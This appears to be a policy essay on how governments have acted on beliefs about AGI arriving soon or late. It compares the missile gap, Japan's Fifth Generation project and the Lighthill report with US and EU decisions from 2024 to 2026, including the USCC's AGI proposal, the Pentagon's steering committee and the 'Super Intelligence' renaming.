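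Most of what worries legislators about AI doesn't depend on AGI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about faked pornography, and a third feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to kill. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that Republican local officials moved towards majority support for regulating AI between surveys in 2022 and 2023, without any announcement of AGI. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, so the officials may have been responding to the product, the publicity or both.

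Magaziner himself came to the issue by the shorter route. He told NOTUS that he realised how important AI was when Nancy Pelosi, who had just stepped down as Speaker of the House, told him in 2023 that it was the biggest issue Congress would face.

Officials who work on national security take AGI much more seriously than Congress appears to. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, about a third of those invited took part, and only about 16 respondents had worked in or for Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The survey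 defined AGI-like systems as "future" AI, which discourages respondents from answering that such systems already exist.

Several of these practitioners described the dependence on industry that worries AI Now. One wrote that policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and others said the government could not independently test what companies told it. A few rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence because companies could define them to attract investment.

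Respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government had no framework or threshold for deciding how to respond if a sign appeared that humans were losing control of AI. One wrote of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

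## What happened in earlier cases, once the facts were known?

Nobody can yet say which members of Congress are right about AGI. But governments have also acted on beliefs about older technologies, and later evidence sometimes showed how accurate those beliefs were. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. In the early 1980s, many feared that Japan would soon lead the world in intelligent computers. In 1973, a British mathematician helped convince officials that much of AI research was unlikely to produce useful results.

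### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in 1957 nobody had a defence against it. The Soviet Union announced a successful test that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The United States planned to have 65 by 1961, and Americans called the expected difference the missile gap.

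*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints two detailed histories of the affair, one by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and one by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The forecasts for mid-1961 shrank as the date approached.

| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| 1958 | At least 100 missiles, possibly 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
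| August 1960 | About 50 launchers (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers; the Air Force thought at least 120, the Army and Navy "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | 4 launchers |

The agencies switched from counting missiles to counting launchers because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. Even the September 1961 figure, which relied on satellite photographs, was too high. Analysts reached the figure of four only later in the decade, after studying the whole Soviet programme.

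According to Kaplan, the figure of 500 came from an earlier forecast of bombers, not from evidence about missiles. In the mid-1950s Air Force intelligence had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it thought a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building batches of five. When the bomber forecast proved wrong, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Analysts still believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 weapons of some kind.

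Early signs suggested that the missile forecast was wrong too. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, said a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting the tests, though the low count could also have meant that the forecast was wrong. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. The 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, conceded that no operational launch site had been identified apart from the test range.

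How much should analysts have concluded from finding nothing? Suppose the Soviets had built n launch sites in random places, and photographs covered a fraction c of the territory where sites could be. The chance of missing every site would be

(1 − c)ⁿ

If the cameras had covered half the territory and there were ten sites, the chance of missing all of them was about one in a thousand. This calculation fails if the Soviets put their sites where the cameras hadn't been, and it is useless if they disguised them. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, gave briefings claiming that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that no ordinary photograph could have counted against.

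In 1961, satellite photographs of suspected missile sites showed either no missiles or unfinished construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that the missile force was mostly a bluff by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. This evidence settled the matter, although the Air Force still dissented.

Officials who revised the forecast before then had trouble being believed. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets would probably build instead of what they could build. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, treats confusion between the two as a main cause of the scare. The change was an improvement, but a week later Senator Lyndon Johnson announced that he would question the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about why the basis for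 the estimates had changed.

### The election and the weapons

In October 1960, John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said on television that the Soviets would lead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on July 23, so he was not ignorant of the intelligence. This matters less than Day suggests, because the official forecast that July was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and an honest briefing would have described a missile gap.

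Kennedy's opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, could not easily reply. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, American spy flights had proved that the Soviets were weak, but Nixon stayed silent because the flights were secret. In fact, the spy planes had never photographed enough of the Soviet Union to prove this, as Bird and Bird explain. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) attributes Kennedy's victory largely to these fears. It is hard to tell whether that is right, because Kennedy won the popular vote by little more than 110,000 votes out of almost 69 million, and many things could have decided an election that close.

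The weapons plans are a better test of how much the belief mattered. In its last weeks, Eisenhower's administration planned for 19 submarines to carry Polaris missiles and for 540 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM that crews could keep ready in underground silos, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. Republicans called it the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported. Yet in March, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) asked for 29 submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He also told Congress that "this nation has not led the world in missile strength".

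The intelligence estimate of September 21, 1961 showed that there was no missile gap. In *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), dated two days later on the National Security Archive's copy, McNamara recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles, enough for 41 submarines. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, so he may not have taken the new figure into account. But his case hardly depended on it. He expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, when the United States would have about 850, and argued that the country needed enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and then destroy Soviet bomber bases and missile sites.

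Officials in the Budget Bureau and the White House argued for fewer missiles and lost. The armed services wanted far more, including 2,600 Minuteman missiles, but McNamara did not approve that many. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued that the final number of missiles depended a good deal on bargaining with the Air Force and Congress.

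The largest increase came after officials had stopped believing in the gap. This could mean the belief never mattered much, but I think that is unlikely.

 

Before the final estimate arrived, Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and his government had moved to double Minuteman production capacity. Preble counts two extra appropriations in 1961 that together raised the defence budget by more than 15%, although Soviet pressure on West Berlin gave Kennedy a separate reason for the second. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* reproduces a recording in which McNamara calls the gap a "myth" and Kennedy jokes that he was one of the people who had spread it, but neither suggests giving up the added missiles.

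### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981, Japanese planners invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. Their preliminary report described machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. They also aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) per second, at least a thousand times faster than existing machines.

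The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about 54 billion yen (some $400 million). Its engineers built computers with hundreds of processors working in parallel and roughly reached the low end of their target speed range. They did not build machines that could converse or translate, which the early plans had promised. Ordinary workstations also improved so quickly that few customers wanted special hardware for logic. *Toward the Future*, an MIT working paper, describes the project more modestly as having "experimented with logic processing and parallel computing".

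Abroad, people treated the project as a threat. It had no plans for commercial products, but the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take over the computer industry, and called for an American response. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software.

Three policies followed:

- In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. It planned to spend about $600 million over five years on chips, parallel computers and AI, with a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles as demonstrations. It had spent about $1 billion by 1993.
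- Also in 1983, Britain began the Alvey programme, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry.
- In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which made it safer for rival companies to do research together. Companies that lost an antitrust case normally had to pay three times the harm they had caused. If they registered a joint research venture under the Act, they would pay only for the actual harm, so $10 million of damage would cost them $10 million instead of $30 million.

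### Did the plans need Japan?

*Project START*, an article for computing professionals, describes Alvey, the European Community's ESPRIT programme and the American research consortium MCC as responses to "Japan's challenge". The *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* also attributes ESPRIT and Alvey to the Tokyo conference, from which government delegations came home convinced that Japan had a better way to organise industrial research. However, as an evaluation of the project's success, the report may overstate the project's influence.

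Much of this policy was already under way. Étienne Davignon, a European commissioner, had been bringing Europe's big electronics companies together before the Tokyo conference. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had technical reasons for wanting more funding for computing, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, then promoted the plan to Congress partly as an answer to Japan. American companies had complained about antitrust law since Japan's joint research on memory chips in the 1970s. These people behaved like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who have proposals ready when an alarm comes.

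The alarm probably still affected how much governments spent and how soon. The case for this is strongest in Britain, where ministers set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom within months of a delegation's return from Tokyo, and the government agreed to pay for AI research it had neglected for a decade. The case is weakest for the American antitrust law, because Japanese companies would have been formidable competitors even without the Fifth Generation project. Fear of Japanese industry in general was also much better founded than fear of this project.

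The policies did not all end when the Japanese project disappointed. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in the late 1980s, before the Japanese had finished, and moved towards supercomputers. Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002) titles its chapter on the end of DARPA's initiative "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". Britain declined to pay for a successor to Alvey on the scale industry wanted. But in 1993, a year after the Japanese project closed, Congress extended the antitrust law to joint production.

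### The Lighthill report

Alvey reversed an earlier British decision that was based on pessimism about AI. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and had never worked on AI. The council published his *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in 1973, with comments from other researchers.

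Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B was the "bridge" between them, mainly building robots with general abilities. He thought A and C were worthwhile, although progress had disappointed people, and expected each to grow closer to the industry or science it served. He thought Category B had largely failed, and that without it AI was hardly a single subject.

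His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, must consider about

35ᵈ

positions. At ten moves this is about 2.8 million billion. A computer a thousand times faster would see less than two moves further in the same time, because 35² is already 1,225. Lighthill argued that methods which worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones, unless people supplied detailed knowledge of each problem.

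John McCarthy, the American who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had ways to reduce it. A chess program can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which in the best case cuts a search ten moves ahead to about 105 million positions. McCarthy also objected to Lighthill's three categories. He regarded AI as the study of problem-solving itself, whether by brains or machines, which Lighthill had included only as a bridge between other subjects. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University joined McCarthy in a televised debate against Lighthill in 1973. Michie's group had a robot, Freddy II, that could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car.

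The council cut its support, and for the next decade AI research in Britain continued on any significant scale at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. He later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Lighthill was only partly to blame for the decline. Edinburgh's researchers were quarrelling, and the historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote. If so, officials may have used his pessimism to support what they already wanted to do, much as Cooper used the Japanese threat.

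Much of the report was sound. AI had fallen well short of what had been promised, especially in translation, and exhaustive search does become hopeless on large problems. But Lighthill was wrong to infer from the failure of 1973's methods that general machines held little promise. Later researchers made most of their progress with machines that learn from large amounts of data, an approach neither side in the televised debate had made central to its case. A system such as GPT-6 Astra, which can write programs, prove theorems and work out unfamiliar games, is hard to fit into his scheme. Still, it took about fifty years to build, and a council that had to spend its money in 1974 could reasonably have wanted results sooner.

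### How the beliefs were corrected

| | Missile gap | Fifth Generation | Lighthill report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the belief | Intelligence agencies, leading Democrats, much of the public | Computer scientists and officials in the US and Europe | Lighthill and the research council |
| Who could check it | A few people with secret photographs and a spy | Visiting experts, once there were machines to test | AI researchers, who wanted the funding |
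| Time to correction | About four years | Up to ten years | Decades for the forecast |
| What happened to policy | The missile build-up grew | Research programmes shrank; the antitrust law stayed and expanded | Funding returned after ten years |

Ministers restored funding for British AI because they were afraid of Japan, before anyone had built a machine that refuted Lighthill. Their fear was exaggerated, as was the pessimism about AI whose effects it helped to undo. In all three cases, policy changed at a different time from the evidence, and commitments with organised supporters lasted longest. For example, the Air Force and its contractors could defend Minuteman, but few people in Britain in 1973 were able to do the same for a robot that assembled toy cars.

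The missile gap is the easiest of the three cases to judge, because both sides were counting the same thing. At the Kennedy Library, the historian John Prados said that anyone can count the trains running in Boston today, but nobody can know what officials will decide about replacing them in ten years. American analysts had to count the missiles the Soviets already had and forecast how many they would build, though CIA officials would have preferred not to forecast at all. Once analysts had good photographs, even people who disagreed about Soviet intentions could agree on what a launcher looked like.

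AGI has no such unit. A satellite could show that there were four launchers rather than 200, but researchers who agree on all of Astra's test scores still disagree about whether it is AGI. The Fifth Generation is a closer comparison, because people could measure inferences per second and still argue over whether the project had succeeded. Legislators can get an answer closer to a launcher count by asking about a particular ability, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help. Testers can check the answer and repeat the test when the next model comes out.

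## How did governments act on claims that AGI was near or far before September 2026?

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a crash programme to build AGI before China could. The commission named no specific, testable ability, and its definition made it hard to tell when the goal had been reached. Systems had to be "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain and also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so a machine that only equalled the best people would meet the first requirement but not the second.

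The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended an AGI programme that it compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners voted for the *2024 Report to Congress*, which lists the programme first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that they considered most important. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. They suggested no budget, and Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted the lack of any specific investment strategy.

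### Was China racing?

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The Commission's evidence on AI is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), a chapter of the same report. Nearly all of that evidence concerns AI in general rather than AGI, and most of it shows the United States ahead.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total research and development spending, 2021 | $806 billion | $668 billion |
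| Share of the world's large language models, September 2023 | 50% | 40% |
| Share of the top 2% of AI researchers working there, 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| AI research articles | 359,415 | 575,258 |
| Citations of those articles | 13.3 million | 8.8 million |

China published more articles, but American ones averaged about 37 citations each, compared with 15 for Chinese ones. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese AI firms were at least two years behind American ones. The trends were a better reason to worry. China's share of the top researchers had been under 3% in 2019, and by June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had caught up with GPT-4 on some measures.

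None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* the day the report came out. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. Lovely also noted that the commissioners called OpenAI "a closed model" and referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These technical mistakes are embarrassing but don't matter much, because the commissioners could make them and still be right about China.

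Lovely's own evidence about China's intentions is also thin. It includes a 2017 national plan that aimed for a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The plan does sound like ordinary industrial policy, but it was a public document released five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024.

The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they published. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a different reason for it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. If that was the reasoning, the proposal didn't require secret evidence of a Chinese programme. This reasoning resembles the early missile-gap forecasts,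 in which analysts estimated what the Soviets could build instead of what they probably would.

Kuiken's caution has some merit. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best American ones, which surprised many people in Washington. But a country can have very good models without a state programme to reach AGI. Randall Schriver of the USCC told Axios that the timing was helpful for a different policy, tighter export controls.

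### What became of the programme

Congress does not seem to have taken up the idea. In February 2025 it was mostly busy with reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for budget bills, according to Axios. The proposal was also not ready to pass because, in Kingdon's terms, the commissioners had a problem and a slogan, but nobody had drafted the policy. Kuiken said the Commission had "sort of left" the question of how to run the programme to the executive branch.

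The Commission then turned its attention elsewhere, asking Congress in November 2025 for a "quantum first" national goal (Breaking Defense, 2025). USCC's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but its main concern is that data from China's factories could give the country an advantage even without the best chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants.

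By August 2026 Kuiken was calling a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters interview reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese nationalist news site 观察者网. The Commission published its next annual report that November. Its AI proposals include security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses and new conditions on chip exports, according to Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which does not mention an AGI programme.

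The belief that China was racing to AGI explains the recommendation quite well, because the published evidence alone could not have led to it. But that belief explains very little about what Congress did. American companies did not wait for a government programme, and OpenAI released Astra less than two years later.

### Human reasoning by next year

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budgets, said that when governments negotiated the current EU budget, "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

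Her argument was about budgets. When the EU negotiated its €1.2 trillion budget for 2021–2027, it assigned about 90% of the money, which left little for anything unexpected, such as AI, storms or floods.

The European Commission later disclosed its sources for the forecast, which included statements by the heads of American AI companies. In November 2025 a group of scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract it. According to an unsigned online profile, *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, a spokesperson said the remark was about planning responsibly for rapid change and was not a firm prediction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect".

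The scientists were right to question the sources, since executives who are raising money gain from such forecasts. The European Commission could have cited better evidence, because the reasoning models released by May 2025 were already much better than GPT-4 at unfamiliar problems.

Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning turned out to be right. Astra's skill at unfamiliar games and the mathematical proofs that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 both support it. For mathematics, "approach" was, if anything, too cautious. The forecast looks less accurate if "human reasoning" means everything a sensible adult can do, including remembering what happened last week and keeping a shop solvent. But von der Leyen didn't say AGI, and the narrower reading is the natural one. If she had retracted the statement because her officials had supported it badly, she would have withdrawn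 a correct forecast.

### Did the forecast change European policy?

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028–2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". She had asked for that flexibility in May, but she had plenty of reasons to want it besides her expectations about AI. For example, the EU had set up a special fund in 2024 to protect its aid to Ukraine from vetoes by individual governments, and she wanted a larger version in the new budget (Euronews, 2025). If she had still expected AI to reach human-level reasoning in 2050, the war, the floods and the memory of the pandemic would probably have led her to propose much the same budget.

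The EU's spending on AI is no better evidence. Heise's *Resilience 2.0* reports that in September 2025 von der Leyen promised heavy investment in "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Her stated reason was European independence. She had already announced the gigafactories in February, three months before the forecast.

Although von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026. The proposed delay is easier to explain if officials saw AI's progress mainly as a commercial opportunity than if they feared it.

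### GPT-5 and the "Doomer narratives"

Three months after von der Leyen's speech, people in Washington were arguing that AGI was not near. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Roytburg (2025) also reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman still planned to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

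Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) includes more of the post, in which he explained his reasoning. The pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

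Sacks did not deny that AI was improving, and he allowed that the situation "could change". Fortune (2025) placed him between Jensen Huang and the more worried Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. But Sacks called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively proved wrong.

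Sacks's evidence shows only that no company is far ahead of the others. They could all still be improving quickly. Suppose five companies each double their models' abilities every six months and release new versions at different times. Their scores would cluster and they would keep overtaking each other, as Sacks observed, and they could all reach AGI within weeks of one another. The same pattern would appear if all five were barely improving. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the models with earlier ones, not with their competitors.

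### Was AI slowing down?

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* made that comparison using data from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier. METR had earlier found that the time horizon of the best models was doubling roughly every seven months.

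A steady doubling of this kind gives a forecast that one can now check:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about 8 hours when OpenAI released Astra 13 months later. Astra can reportedly work for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. If the two figures are comparable, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months, so progress sped up after officials had called imminent AGI a false alarm.

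GPT-5's Hendrycks score was more than double GPT-4's, but OpenAI had released several improved models in between. People who had been using those models saw only the last small step, which is partly why GPT-5 disappointed them. Transformer argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger improvement. The choice of name may explain a good part of the belief that AI had stalled.

Sacks was right about competition, however. More than a year later, no company had pulled decisively ahead, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still beat Astra on some tests. That remains a fair argument against one account of how AGI would arrive, in which a single company pulls decisively ahead.

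### Chips and state laws

The argument was useful to an administration that wanted to sell chips to China. Selling advanced chips to a rival looks reckless if AGI is about to arrive and will give its first owner a lasting advantage. But if AGI is far off, or if nobody can keep a lead in it, a government can treat chips more like other exports and worry about market share. An official who thinks the gravest dangers are imaginary will also more easily conclude that the burden of fifty sets of state rules outweighs their benefits.

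But the administration had adopted both positions before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the launch cannot have caused either. In July it told Nvidia that it would again license sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Republicans in Congress had also tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

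The White House went further in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. GPT-5's reception came before both decisions and could have influenced them, but it probably wasn't necessary for either. Supporters of a single federal standard also had a complaint about state laws that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. According to the account of the Republican position in Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, they said that laws against "algorithmic discrimination" would force political bias into AI.

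Disbelief that AGI was near may have mattered more by weakening objections. An official who thought AGI was two years away would have had a strong reason to oppose the H200 sales, while one who had just heard that AGI was overhyped might have let them pass. Such an effect would leave few records, but my guess is that it was small for state laws and larger for chip sales, where the main case for restrictions depended on how powerful AI would soon become.

 

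### The Pentagon's steering committee

Four months after GPT-5's launch, Congress passed an order for the Defense Department to prepare for AGI. It is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which was enacted on December 18, 2025. The order ran against a prediction by the publication Transformer that policymakers would accept the story of an AI slowdown and that preparing for very powerful AI would come to seem less urgent.

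Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the timetable. The defence secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, it must meet every quarter, and it must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, counts the section as a success and lists several of its tasks:

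- The committee must study how advanced AI and AGI might develop, and how soon.
- It must assess how far adversaries and competitors have got towards AGI.

The committee must also write policy on how the department will evaluate and govern such systems and reduce their risks, as the legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain. It can do all of this without finding that any existing model is AGI. Even if it thought AGI was twenty years away, it would still have to assess adversaries and write a forecast.

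An earlier Senate bill called the committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*. That bill put the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, in charge. Congress removed AGI from the committee's name but kept it as part of the committee's work. The new name is easier to defend to a colleague who thinks AGI is unrealistic. Lawfare also describes the committee's job broadly, as planning for future AI systems, including AGI.

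Most of the members who voted for the defence act may have had no opinion about AGI, since they were also voting for the rest of the country's defence policy. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year, and that this one contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The AGI section depended more on the beliefs of the few legislators and staff who wrote it and kept it in. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the section was in the compromise text that negotiators from the two chambers unveiled in December.

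Those few people didn't need to be confident that AGI was coming either. Suppose preparation costs C and would bring a benefit G if AGI arrived soon, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that AGI arrives soon, preparing is worthwhile when

p × G > C, or p > C ÷ G

A legislator who put the chance of AGI at 5% could reasonably vote for the steering committee and against a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. As a hypothetical example, a committee that cost $10 million and would save $10 billion if AGI came would be worth funding at any chance above 0.1%. A crash programme that cost $200 billion and would bring in $1 trillion would be worth funding only if the chance were above 20%, even before counting the risk of provoking China into a race.

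Even a small probability of AGI is enough to justify a committee, but senior officials can meet every quarter and still learn little, especially if they depend on AI companies for information, as several of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 feared. If the Pentagon kept to the timetable, the committee would have met about twice by the time Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived, and its report to Congress was due almost five months later.

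## What did renaming AI "Super Intelligence" change in US policy?

Congress left AGI out of the name of the Pentagon's steering committee, making the name less ambitious. Nine months later, President Trump gave everything the law calls artificial intelligence a grander name, "Super Intelligence," across the whole executive branch.

Trump announced the new name on September 22, 2026, the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

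Trump's followers are not a random sample of Americans, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, less than half a percentage point, does not apply. They also could not vote to keep the old name, so the result doesn't show that even they wanted a new one.

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which justifies the new name by what AI can now do. In passages quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order describes today's technologies as far beyond what people envisioned when they first spoke of artificial intelligence, and states that the best systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

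That is a fair description of the best systems, since OpenAI's models had produced new mathematics that same month. But the order underrates what people envisioned when John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and listed self-improvement among the topics to study. By "artificial" they meant made by people, as in artificial light. Trump's complaint was essentially that people take the word to mean fake, as in artificial flowers.

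### A spam filter counts

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. That section describes a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, such systems take in information from machines and people, automatically turn it into models, and use the models to work out options.

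An ordinary spam filter does all of this. Its owner gives it an objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. From messages that users have marked as junk, it learns how often each word appears in junk and in genuine mail. Suppose 40% of incoming mail is junk, and the word "prize" appears in 5% of junk messages but only 0.1% of genuine ones. When a message containing "prize" arrives, the filter applies Bayes' rule:

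P(junk given "prize") = (0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.6) ≈ 0.97

A spam filter makes a prediction, such as that a message is 97% likely to be junk, and a decision to move the message to another folder, which changes a virtual environment, the inbox. Programmers have built filters like this since the 1990s. Since September 29, federal agencies have been supposed to call such a filter Super Intelligence when they describe one on their websites.

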